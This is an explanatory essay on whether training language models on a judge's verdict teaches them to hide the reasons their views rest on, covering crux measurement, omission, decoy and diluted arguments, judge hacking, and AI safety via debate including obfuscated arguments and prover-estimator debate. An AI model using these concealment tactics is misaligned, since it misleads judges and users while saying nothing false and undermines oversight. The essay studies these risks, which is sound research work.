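# Does Training AI Models to Win Arguments Teach Them to Hide Their Cruxes?

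## What a crux is and how an argument can hide it

A crux is a reason that would change a person's belief if they gave it up. The term comes from the teaching of practical reasoning, and researchers have since applied it to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Developers can train such a model by rewarding it whenever it persuades a listener. People who argue to win often give reasons other than the ones that convinced them, and a model rewarded for persuading might learn to do the same. It is hard to find out whether it does, partly because a hidden crux is easy to confuse with several more innocent things.

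### Crux and double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, explained the idea of a crux in an essay in late 2016. Suppose two people disagree about a claim A, such as that middle school students should wear uniforms. A crux for the person who accepts A is another belief, B, for which it holds that if B proved untrue, "that would be sufficient to make you think A was false, too". A double crux is a crux for both people that they also disagree about. In the uniforms case, it might be the claim that uniforms blur class distinctions, because rich and poor students can no longer judge one another by their clothes. Ideally, B is more concrete than A and easier to look up or test.

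The procedure for finding a double crux has five steps. First, the pair find a disagreement, which may be one of degree, such as when one thinks a claim 60% likely and the other 90%. Second, they pin it down by defining terms and choosing a specific test case. CFAR suggests debating whether you should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday morning instead of whether you should be more outgoing. Third, they look for cruxes, either by listing them alone and comparing lists or by searching aloud, each saying what it would take to make them drop the belief. Fourth, in a check that CFAR calls resonating, both people imagine the world with B true and with B false, state the result as an if-then sentence, and watch for any hesitation they have not voiced. A hesitation suggests that the belief does not really rest on B. Fifth, they repeat the process, often with B in place of A, until they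 reach a question that research could settle.

The pair have succeeded once they accept the same if-then statements, even if they haven't settled B. For example, they might agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and should not if they don't. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Duncan Sabien describes the method as tentative and says it rests on informal theories of social interaction and has not yet been formally studied. He also loosens the definition, so that B need only have the potential to change either person's mind about A. Some loosening is probably unavoidable, since CFAR itself allows that a person may have no single crux but instead "something like eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient".

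### How much a belief depends on a reason

To see how a crux can be measured, suppose a language model has read the file on a road bridge and is 0.80 confident that the bridge should close. Three items in the file favour closure: an old corrosion report, an argument about cost, and the fact that the detour is short. The model recommends closure whenever its confidence is above 0.50. The table shows its confidence after only one item is removed from the file.

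| Item removed | Confidence without it | Influence | Crux? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old corrosion report | 0.35 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Cost argument | 0.74 | 0.06 | No |
| Short detour | 0.76 | 0.04 | No |

The influence of a reason r on a belief b is P(b given r) minus P(b given not r), and r is a crux when removing it moves b across the decision threshold. Only the corrosion report is a crux here. Even if the two smaller effects add up, removing both the cost argument and the detour leaves the model's probability at 0.70, which still favours closing the bridge. Influence is a matter of degree, but whether a reason is a crux also depends on the threshold for the decision. If the city required 0.78 before closing a bridge, all three items would be cruxes, and at 0.30 none would be.

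The philosopher David Christensen defends this difference as a measure of support in *Measuring Confirmation* (1999). The more familiar measure is P(b given r) minus P(b), the amount by which learning r would raise your confidence in b. It fails when you already accept r, as someone arguing from r normally does. Christensen gives the example of a fair die rolled out of sight. If the number is low (1 to 3), the chance that it is odd is 2/3; if it is high, the chance is 1/3. Suppose you become 99% sure that it is low. Your confidence in "odd" rises to about 0.663, and the familiar measure of what "low" contributes shrinks from 1/6 to about 0.003, although "low" is now the main support for your belief. The difference between the two conditional probabilities stays at 1/3 throughout. This difference equals the familiar measure divided by P(not r), which corrects for how little room is left to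 become surer of r.

But "not r" is ambiguous. It can mean that r is false, or that the believer never knew r. The bridge figures use the second meaning, because someone removed the report from the file. If the model had instead learned that the inspectors found no corrosion, its confidence might have dropped below 0.35, because a clean inspection is a reason to keep the bridge open. Christensen reports a standard objection to the second reading, which is that nothing determines what a person would have believed if they had never known r. This objection is weaker for a language model because an experimenter can delete the report and run the model again, although the result may still depend on what, if anything, replaces the report.

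Redundant reasons are a more serious difficulty. Christensen imagines a man who thinks there is an even chance that deer live in a wood. Droppings or a shed antler would each be strong evidence. Once he has found both, he would remain nearly certain if he lost either one, so on this measure neither find significantly supports the conclusion that deer live there, but the claim that at least one of the two is there does. The same would happen if the bridge file held a second corrosion report as good as the first. Each report alone would seem unimportant but the pair would be the crux, so anyone who removes reasons only one at a time will miss it.

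### In what sense a model has beliefs and reasons

A language model may answer the same question differently when the wording changes, so speaking of its "confidence" needs some justification. A modest sense of the word is enough here, in which a model has a belief to the extent that its answers to differently worded versions of a question are consistent. A consideration is an operative reason if changing it changes those answers.

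Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the first half of this. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They gave each model 16 requests per case, including requests for a plain probability, yes-or-no decisions and bets at stated odds. From some of the answers they inferred one number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. In the best of these models, the answer to a single request for a probability provided over 90% of that predictive power. The most capable models also came close to acting on a fixed threshold, as the model in the bridge case does. Weaker models were much less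 coherent, and their thresholds often moved when Smolin and Wilder rephrased the same decision as a bet.

Beliefs in this sense can vary even within one model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each stretch of reasoning. Roughly half of the variation in the answers came from which stretch of reasoning came before them. A figure such as 0.80 is therefore best read as an average over many runs. A strong belief also need not be stable. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats strength and stability as separate properties, and its experiments showed little exact probabilistic coherence among models' beliefs.

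A coherent answer does not reveal which considerations produced it. A model's stated reasons, which appear in its argument or explanation, may differ from its operative reasons, those that produced the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which the two match. Measuring it requires a counterfactual test, in which an experimenter changes one consideration and checks whether the answer changes as the stated reasons imply.

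### Training a model on a judge's verdict

In reinforcement learning, a model writes a response, some procedure gives the response a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Over many thousands of rounds, the model drifts towards whatever is rewarded, whether or not its developers intended it. When a model is trained to persuade, the reward depends on a judge, who may be a person or another model. The reward might be 1 if the judge rules for the model and 0 if not, or it might be how far the judge's stated belief moved. The model can increase its reward by being right and showing this clearly, or by exploiting the judge's mistakes, which researchers call judge hacking.

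In consultancy, one model argues to a judge without an opponent. The judge may ask questions before ruling, but usually knows less about the matter than the model does and may not be able to see the file. A user who asks a chatbot for advice on an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position. If the bridge model leaves out the corrosion report, the judge may have no way of learning that it exists.

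In debate training, two models, often copies of one another, defend rival answers in alternating speeches. A judge picks the winner, which gains as much reward as the other model loses. Developers hope that each side will expose the other's errors, so that a judge who could not have answered the question alone can still rule correctly. Developers commonly assign the sides, so a model may have to defend an answer it does not believe. If a model is told to argue that the bridge should stay open but does not believe it should, the model has no crux for that position. The report is then the best evidence against the model's own case, and leaving it out conceals both what the model believes and why.

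In either setting, the verdict may depend on something other than the arguer's crux. Suppose the judge of the bridge case is a council member who worries mostly about money. Cost then decides the verdict, although it shifts the model's view by only 0.06. Any good adviser would address that worry, and doing so is not in itself deceptive. But it misleads the council member if they conclude that the model favours closure because of cost.

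A person's own crux can be very different from their listener's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 people who feared that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics. The institute asked them for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would shift their beliefs the most. The worried group's best questions tended to concern research on aligning AI with human aims, while the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The institute concluded that, in many cases, investigating one group's uncertainties would not persuade the other. The best shared question would have narrowed the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. An arguer who openly starts with their own crux may therefore fail to persuade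 the listener.

The same distinction matters for benchmarks, because the "crux" they measure is not always the arguer's own. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) had eight models propose sub-questions for 293 questions traded on the prediction market Polymarket, and scored each sub-question by how far the market price moved when it resolved. They estimate the expected fall in uncertainty, H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1−q)H(p₀), where p is the market's probability beforehand, q is the chance that the sub-question resolves "yes", p₁ and p₀ are the market's probabilities after a "yes" and a "no", and H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Even the strongest models only narrowly beat a baseline that picked the moment of resolution at random. A good score reflects skill at finding what would move traders, which is close to the skill of finding a judge's deciding issue. A model could score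 well without being able, or inclined, to name its own crux.

### Forms of hiding

To fully disclose its crux in the bridge case, the model would only need to tell the judge that its view rests on an old corrosion report and how much it trusts that report. The simplest failure is omission, where the model argues from cost and the detour and never mentions corrosion. Omission becomes worse when the model offers a decoy reason, telling the judge that the savings settle the matter when its confidence would still be 0.74 without them.

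In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives human examples of decoy objections. An investor turns down a young company, saying that its sales should be growing a little faster, or a listener dismisses a strange idea, saying that the speaker has no PhD. Yudkowsky points out that the speaker could get the PhD and still be dismissed on new grounds. You can recognize a decoy because answering it doesn't change the other person's mind.

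A model can dilute a crux without falsely emphasizing any other point. It mentions the corrosion report, but as the seventh item in a long list, between the state of the paint and the age of the railings. Such a list can look thorough. Sabien describes people who bury their true crux "in a list of eleven supporting points", hoping, consciously or not, that their opponent will waste time on the others.

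Refusal to concede comes later in the exchange. The judge discovers that the report describes a different bridge, and the model's confidence drops to 0.35, but the model keeps arguing for closure on grounds of cost without acknowledging that anything has changed. An observer would struggle to distinguish this from honestly discovering another reason. Sabien notes that people who lose their stated reasons may find they had unstated ones all along.

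Fabricated support, such as an invented inspection or repair estimate, is the crudest form. The invention cannot be the model's crux, because the model did not use it to reach its view. This form is also the easiest to catch, because a checker can compare the claim with the file. Omission and dilution can consist entirely of true sentences, and so can a decoy if the model uses only emphasis to make it seem important. When they do, an experiment that counts false statements would miss them.

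### Three states that look alike

Suppose the bridge model has been trained on a judge's verdict and now argues only from cost and the detour. It may be hiding its crux. If so, removing the report still lowers its confidence to 0.35, and the model can name the report when nothing depends on the answer.

The model's grounds may instead have changed. After arguing from cost so often, it may now give cost real weight, so that without the report its confidence falls only to 0.70. What it says is then an honest account of its new state of mind. This can happen through self-persuasion, in which one comes to believe a position because one has to argue for it. Whether this counts as hiding depends on how one defines the real reason. Yudkowsky defines it as whatever was decisive "as a matter of historical fact" when the person first reacted. Christensen's deer case is evidence against this historical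 definition. If the man finds the droppings before the antler, only the droppings raise his confidence much, but afterwards the antler is just as good a reason for what he believes. Defining a crux by removal picks out what the belief depends on now, so a model whose grounds have shifted has a new crux, or none, and is not hiding the old one.

The third possibility is that the model has lost the ability to identify its own crux. Removing the report still lowers its confidence to 0.35, but it does not name the report even when it has every reason to be frank. Yudkowsky thinks this is common in people. When asked why they reject an idea, they search for a justification, and the one they find may not be the true cause. CFAR's procedure assumes, more optimistically, that each person has "a tremendous comparative advantage" in knowing the structure of their own beliefs.

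Direct evidence from language models supports the gloomier view. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast 59 college basketball games nine times each from fixed scouting reports. They then compared the forecasts in pairs to find the factual questions on which the runs took different sides. They also gave the model all the scouting reports and asked it to predict those questions in advance. After grouping paraphrases, they found that 13.4% of the groups contained both predicted and actual questions, compared with 39.2% when they shuffled the labels at random. For one game, the model predicted a dispute about free throws, but its forecasts differed on questions such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Models were at most marginally better at predicting the cruxes of their own forecasts than those of another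 model's, so they showed little, if any, of the advantage that CFAR assumes people have in identifying their own cruxes.

This result applies only indirectly to the bridge example, because Reber and colleagues define a crux as a question that a model's runs answer differently and whose answer may have changed the conclusion. If every run interpreted the corrosion report the same way, the report would not count as a crux, even if removing it greatly lowered the model's confidence. The predictors they tested were also mostly small models. But a model cannot deliberately withhold what its view depends on if it cannot identify it, so a model's failure to mention a crux is weak evidence of concealment until someone has shown that the model could have named it. Models did better when Reber and colleagues had them extract cruxes from one finished forecast. The overlap on the basketball games was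 then 18.8% against a shuffled baseline of 25.1%, a much smaller shortfall, and on a second set of questions about world events it matched the baseline.

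## When hiding a crux pays

Suppose the bridge model can name its crux. Training on a judge's verdict will favour naming it only if doing so wins more cases than staying silent. In an invented example, the council member acting as judge rules for closure with probability 0.65 when the model argues from cost and the short detour. The probability is only 0.50 when the model says its view rests on the old corrosion report, because the report looks weak to someone who does not share the model's trust in it. Disclosure therefore lowers the model's probability of winning by 0.15.

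In consultancy, nothing offsets that disadvantage. Across a thousand similar cases, speeches about cost would win about 650 times and speeches about corrosion about 500 times. Training would therefore make speeches about cost more common, even if the model never planned to deceive anyone.

### The risk of exposure

Debate training adds an opponent, who here argues for keeping the bridge open and exposes the omission with probability d. After exposure, the model wins with probability 0.30, because the judge has learned that the case rests on a weak report and that the model avoided mentioning it. A model that hides the crux therefore wins with probability 0.65(1 − d) + 0.30d, or 0.65 − 0.35d. A model that discloses it wins with probability 0.50, so hiding is worse when d exceeds 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43.

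More generally, let H be the chance of winning if the crux stays hidden, D the chance after disclosing it, and E the chance if the opponent exposes it. Disclosing the crux gives a better chance of winning than trying to hide it when d, the chance that the opponent exposes a hidden crux, is greater than (H − D)/(H − E). The table varies one number at a time.

| Situation | H | D | E | Disclosure pays when d exceeds |
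|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Exposure always loses the case | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Judge gives more credit for candour | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Judge does not mind the omission | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Never |

In the last row, the judge marks the model down for the weak report but not for staying silent about it, so the model does no worse by hiding the report than by disclosing it, even when exposure is certain. With these numbers, slightly more credit for candour lowers the threshold further than the harshest possible penalty for evasion does.

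A d of 0.43 is hard to reach because the opponent has to notice the report in the file, guess that the model relied on it, devote part of a speech to it, and convince the judge. Even if each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time, d is only 0.41.

The opponent also needs a motive to expose the hidden crux. The corrosion report is evidence for closing the bridge, so an opponent who brings it up gives the judge a reason to rule for the model. This makes sense only if the report's weakness or the model's evasiveness will sway the judge more than the corrosion will. If the report were convincing, the opponent would keep quiet about it, but the model would also have little reason to hide it. The incentive to hide a crux is strongest when the arguer trusts it more than the judge would, as with a source of doubtful standing or a hunch formed from many past cases.

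### Persuasion without false statements

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that knowing what an arguer wants is not enough for a judge to correct for it, even if she updates her beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both start out 30% confident of guilt, and with no further evidence the judge acquits. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report its full outcome.

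If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation. If the defendant is guilty, it always points to guilt. If the defendant is innocent, it points to guilt with probability 3/7 and otherwise to innocence. Out of 100 defendants, it therefore points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the result points to guilt, the judge thinks the defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, which in this model is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions. Her verdicts are correct in 70 of the 100 cases, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence.

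The bridge model would be in a similar position if it could decide what to look into before speaking. It might request an estimate of repair costs, which would probably favour closure, but not a new inspection, which could go either way. Everything it then told the council member would be true.

In the example, the judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose, and the prosecutor cannot distort or conceal the result. This rarely holds for a language model's judge, because someone who reads only the model's finished speech does not know what it considered beforehand. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Stewart (2025) analyses a sender who gathers information privately and then chooses which verifiable findings to reveal. The receiver does not know how many experiments the sender could run, so cannot tell whether any findings are missing. Under general conditions, this sender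 can do as well as one who committed in advance to reporting everything.

These results concern the judge's beliefs about the defendant or the bridge. The prosecutor's own opinion of the defendant plays no part, since he wants a conviction either way, much like a model that has to defend an assigned side. The results still show that an arguer can gain from selection alone, even when the judge expects it.

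### When silence counts as bad news

Older research gives more reason to hope that concealment won't pay. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or be vague but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. Economists call this unraveling. The seller with the fullest box discloses the number, which makes buyers expect less from those who stay silent, so the seller with the next fullest box discloses too, and so on down to the emptiest.

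Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold but not falsify them. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. By the same logic, a council member who heard nothing about the bridge's condition would assume that the inspectors had found it sound. The model would then do better to produce even a weak corrosion report, and arguing from cost alone would have a lower probability of winning than the 0.65 assumed above.

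Milgrom points out that this requires a buyer who can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". A judge who has not seen the file cannot verify that. Milgrom suggests relaxing the assumption by leaving the buyer unsure how much data the salesman has, which is close to the situation Stewart later analysed.

Limited attention also weakens the result. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only k pieces of data, and there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the k most favourable. The buyer infers that the unreported pieces are no better than the weakest reported one, but never learns what they were. If the council member has time for two points, and cost and the detour would sway her most, the model should raise those two even if its own view rests on something else.

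Unraveling also requires the speaker to know what the listener would count as good news. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) argues for non-disclosure when the audience's preferences are uncertain. An old corrosion report might alarm one council member but suggest to another that the model has no better evidence.

Even a judge who has read the whole file cannot tell from it how much each item matters to the model. Buyers can open a box and count the apples, but a council member has no similar way to check the statement "without this report I would not recommend closure". Grossman excludes claims of this kind from his result, giving the example of a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, which a patient cannot easily verify.

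Suspicion of silence forces out the truth only when claims can be checked. A seller with six apples cannot use the same label as a seller with seven, because buyers can count the apples, so labels separate good boxes from bad ones. But any model can say that cost was decisive, and judges have no way to check. If judges began to treat silence about cruxes as a bad sign, models would learn to name a crux, and they could name a false one as easily as the real one.

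Grossman does offer a way around the problem. Buyers cannot easily verify how well a manufacturer built a car, but they can see whether it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdown can stand in for a claim about quality. A model could give a similar warranty by agreeing to withdraw its recommendation if its named crux proved false. Naming a decoy would then be risky. If the model named cost as its crux and the cost estimate proved wrong, it would have to withdraw a recommendation in which it still had a confidence of 0.74. But this risk affects training only if the model's reward depends on what happens after the judge rules.

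### The theoretical case for debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed relying on an opponent instead of the judge's suspicion. Their central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, they hope both sides will tell the truth as convincingly as they can once neither can improve its play. They add that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

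"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates debate with a game in which two people can see a photograph and the judge cannot. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and marks a small rectangle that she says is centred on the cat's green eye. Bob has to claim that the photograph shows a dog, so he says the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each of Bob's inventions has to fit the rest of the picture, and the dispute narrows to a single pixel, which Alice can reveal to the judge.

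The formal version replaces the judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If one debater may offer evidence, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Each further round of reply extends the range of questions the judge can settle, and with polynomially many rounds that range reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

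Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. She splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that number and do some addition, but Alice cannot win with a false total. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

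In the payoff model, a perfect opponent pushes d towards 1 for any false statement that matters. The proposal also had judges vote automatically against a debater caught in a lie, which sets E to zero. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that under this rule, optimal debaters never lie if lies are easier to refute than truths. But a model that leaves out the corrosion report has not lied. Irving and colleagues partly anticipate this by suggesting that judges also punish misleading behaviour when the other side reveals it.

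These debates stay short by following a single line of argument, which also makes them poor guides to what the debaters think. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice proposes a holiday in Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Irving and colleagues say that the full reason for the right answer is the whole tree of possible arguments, and that a debate between strong players follows just one path through it. The verdict may therefore depend on when the passport would arrive, even if Alice chose Alaska for its glaciers, so the deciding issue need not be a crux for either debater.

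A second rule, that a debater wins by finding a flaw in any one of the opponent's arguments, may actively discourage disclosure. Revealing a shaky crux then risks losing the debate, so a careful debater would rather defend two modest but solid points. For arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence, Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state their confidence in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. With this change, the bridge model could safely mention the old report if it said how doubtful the report was.

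### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes tests of the game with human judges and debaters, mostly on physics questions. They found several weaknesses and repaired most of them. One was that debaters could win by overstating their confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever turns out to have been closer, the exaggerator wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore replaced wins with a scoring rule based on the probabilities that debaters state. With a logarithmic score, for example, the exaggerator gains about 0.02 when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so honesty scores higher on average. Rewarding only wins thus discourages one part of disclosing a crux, which is saying how sure one is.

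They found no solution to what they call obfuscated arguments. Such an argument contains a fatal error that neither debater can locate, though both know the conclusion is wrong. Their example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors because none lies below some number X and none lies above it. The honest debater can run a test that proves the number has factors, and so knows that one of the two statements is false. But the honest debater can't say which one without finding a factor, which is enormously harder. The dishonest debater can likewise reply that the proof behind the test must contain a mistake somewhere. A judge who checks a few steps on either side will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

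Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look so different. But they could build less conspicuous examples for every physics question they had been studying. A debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that it supports their answer, and repeats. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has a stock of substantial false claims to build on. If one step in a thousand is false and the opponent can only check steps at random, a single check has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the false step, so d in the payoff model is 0.001.

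They also considered whether judges could spot such arguments because they differ from the reasoning that led the debater to the belief. They concluded that this would not work, because an honest debater may also have to argue differently from how they reasoned. An experienced engineer may be justified in being 90% sure that a bridge is unsafe because it resembles others that failed, without being able to write out steps that a layperson could verify. To win, the engineer argues from load calculations instead. The conclusion and every step may be true, but the engineer never mentions the resemblance, which is their actual crux.

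### Prover-estimator debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) was the first reply to the problem of limited computing power. In its protocols, an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation even if the dishonest one uses exponentially more. But this requires debaters to write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge, instead of focusing on one disputed part.

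*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate that still narrows to one subclaim at a time. One model, the prover, answers the question and breaks its answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to give a probability for each subclaim. The prover then picks a subclaim for the next round, says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right, and breaks it down further. The prover's reward grows with the size of the estimator's error, provided the prover named the direction correctly. In the middle rounds, the error is the mismatch between the estimator's earlier probabilities and its new ones. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the new probabilities.

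The estimator doesn't need to find the hidden flaw. Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is very likely true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. A prover gains almost nothing unless it can point to a particular mistake in the probabilities.

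Two assumptions ensure that an honest prover can still win. Provability requires that a single model be able to answer every subquestion correctly. Stability requires that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of changing, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. When a conclusion needs all ten of its steps, ρ is 10, because a 1% risk in each can amount to a 10% risk overall. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. Their original definition of stability made their main theorem wrong, and they have since corrected both.

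Under these assumptions, a prover that plays optimally against an optimally responding estimator answers almost all questions correctly. Without stability, the estimator can still beat a dishonest prover using not much more compute than the prover, but some true conclusions also lose.

It is uncertain how many real questions meet the conditions. Barnes and Christiano had already concluded that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments small or robust enough to verify. The rewards may also be too small to train on. An honest prover is guaranteed a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is now the depth of the breakdown. With ρ = 4 and a depth of 3, that is 1/256. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things a safety case would need in addition to debate.

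### True verdicts from insincere reasons

Even if every assumption held, the theorem would guarantee only that the prover's answer is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the prover to find just one stable way of breaking down its answer, which need not be how it reached that answer. A prover that favors closure because of corrosion could win with subclaims about traffic loads, and would earn its full reward if those subclaims were true and supported closure.

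Stability also doesn't measure how much a view depends on a reason. If an argument rests entirely on one corrosion report, that report is a crux, and the argument has ρ = 1, the lowest value possible for an argument whose subclaims matter at all. An argument that needs only one of two equally good reports also has ρ = 1, although neither report alone is a crux.

A debate can therefore reach the right verdict even when both models hide their cruxes. Suppose the bridge really should close. One model believes this because of the corrosion report but argues from cost. The other believes the bridge is safe because an engineer it trusts said so, but argues that closure would hurt local shops. The council member weighs repair bills against lost trade and rules for closure. The verdict is correct, neither model has said anything false, and the training algorithm reinforces the speech about cost.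 Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) make the general point in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict need not determine which arguments the debaters used to support it.

The council would still be worse off for not knowing the reasons. If a cheaper repair quote arrived the next year, the council might reopen the bridge because nobody had told it about the corrosion. Conversely, a model that names the corrosion report and says exactly how much it trusts the report is sincere, even if the report turns out to describe another bridge and the verdict is wrong.

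Pressure towards true verdicts does help sincerity when a model's crux is also strong evidence. If the corrosion report is the best evidence about whether the bridge should close, a strong opponent and an attentive judge will tend to bring it into the debate, whatever the models would prefer to discuss. They will find it harder to bring out how much the report matters to the model. Even an opponent that is a copy of the model may not know, since the models that Reber and colleagues tested predicted their own cruxes poorly.

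Barnes and Christiano's version of debate includes a form of cross-examination that might reveal more. The organisers save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent may later question that copy, which has no access to the debate since then. This catches debaters who change their meaning when it suits them. An opponent could ask the copy whether it would still recommend closure without the report, but a model that had learned to give the same decoy every time would answer consistently and pass. An opponent can expose a missing report by quoting the file, but needs a counterfactual test to show how much weight the report carried.

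## What competitive debate teaches human debaters

School and university debaters are the nearest human equivalent of a model in debate training. They spend years arguing for sides they did not choose, before a judge who picks the winner. Most international university tournaments use the British Parliamentary format, in which two teams of two argue for a motion and two argue against it, with 15 minutes to prepare and no research. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele ran the experiments in *Self-Persuasion* (2022) at tournaments of this kind. In American policy debate, pairs of students research one topic for a year and argue it from both sides.

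### What the rules reward

Organisers assign the sides by lot, so a debater who approves of free movement within the European Union may have to argue that it was a mistake. In about half her rounds, she will draw the side she disagrees with, and naming her crux would help the other team win because it supports their case. In the other rounds, she can use her crux, but she gets no extra credit for believing it.

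The judge decides the round based on what the debaters say in it. Policy judges often try to put aside everything they already think about the topic, which *The Wild World of Policy Debate* calls judging tabula rasa. Unlike the buyers in Milgrom's market, such a judge is not supposed to treat silence as bad news, so a debater isn't penalized for leaving out why she holds her view if her opponents don't raise it.

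By convention, policy judges also treat an argument as conceded if the other team fails to answer it. Debaters therefore track every point, and Adams (2024) describes a 20-year-old explaining how shorthand and arrows give competitors an edge in doing so. The convention helpfully keeps teams from ignoring strong objections. But it also rewards raising any point that takes ten seconds to state and thirty to answer, whether or not anyone believes it. A debater who spent her whole speech on her crux, and on how sure she was of it, would be treated as conceding everything else.

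This is one reason policy debaters speak so quickly. Greene and Hicks, in *Debating Conviction*, write that the first thing a newcomer notices is that participants "talk very, very fast". Speed doesn't stop a debater from mentioning her crux, but it tends to bury the crux among many other points, which is the dilution Sabien complained of.

British Parliamentary rules can push debaters away from their cruxes in another way. The second team on each side must add new arguments while defending the first team's general direction, according to the speaking roles listed in Schwardmann and colleagues' online appendix. If the first team has already used the reason that convinces a debater on the second team, she has to find a different one.

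The last speakers may not add new arguments. They summarise the debate from their own side's point of view, and good ones tell the judge which question should settle it. In policy debate, teams usually drop most of their earlier arguments in the final speeches to concentrate on one or two. In the National Debate Tournament's *2016 Final Round Ballots* (2016), one judge of the American college final named a cross-examination as perhaps the best illustration of how Harvard won. Closing speeches reward debaters for finding the deciding issue and stating it plainly, which is useful practice for disclosing a crux. But the issue they have to find is the one that will decide the debate for the judge, and a debater who realises near the end that her own view rests on something she hasn't mentioned can no longer bring it up.

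### How arguing changes what debaters believe

The rules give debaters good reason to hide their cruxes, but they may have less to hide if arguing for a side changes what they believe. Schwardmann and colleagues tested for such a change at four tournaments, two held in person in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019 and two held online by Amsterdam and the London School of Economics in 2020 and 2021. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 motions. Because debaters were randomly assigned to sides, a systematic difference in belief between the two sides can be attributed to the assignment.

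Debaters answered questions at the start of the tournament, after preparing their speeches, and after the hour-long debate but before hearing the result. They estimated the probability of factual statements that would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement, one statement was that over 35% of UK citizens in a 2018 poll thought the Schengen Area brought their country more disadvantages than advantages. Debaters also estimated how likely the side proposing the motion was to win at least half of the other rooms debating it, which measured their confidence in the case separately from confidence in their own skill. They also divided money between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched one side of the motion.

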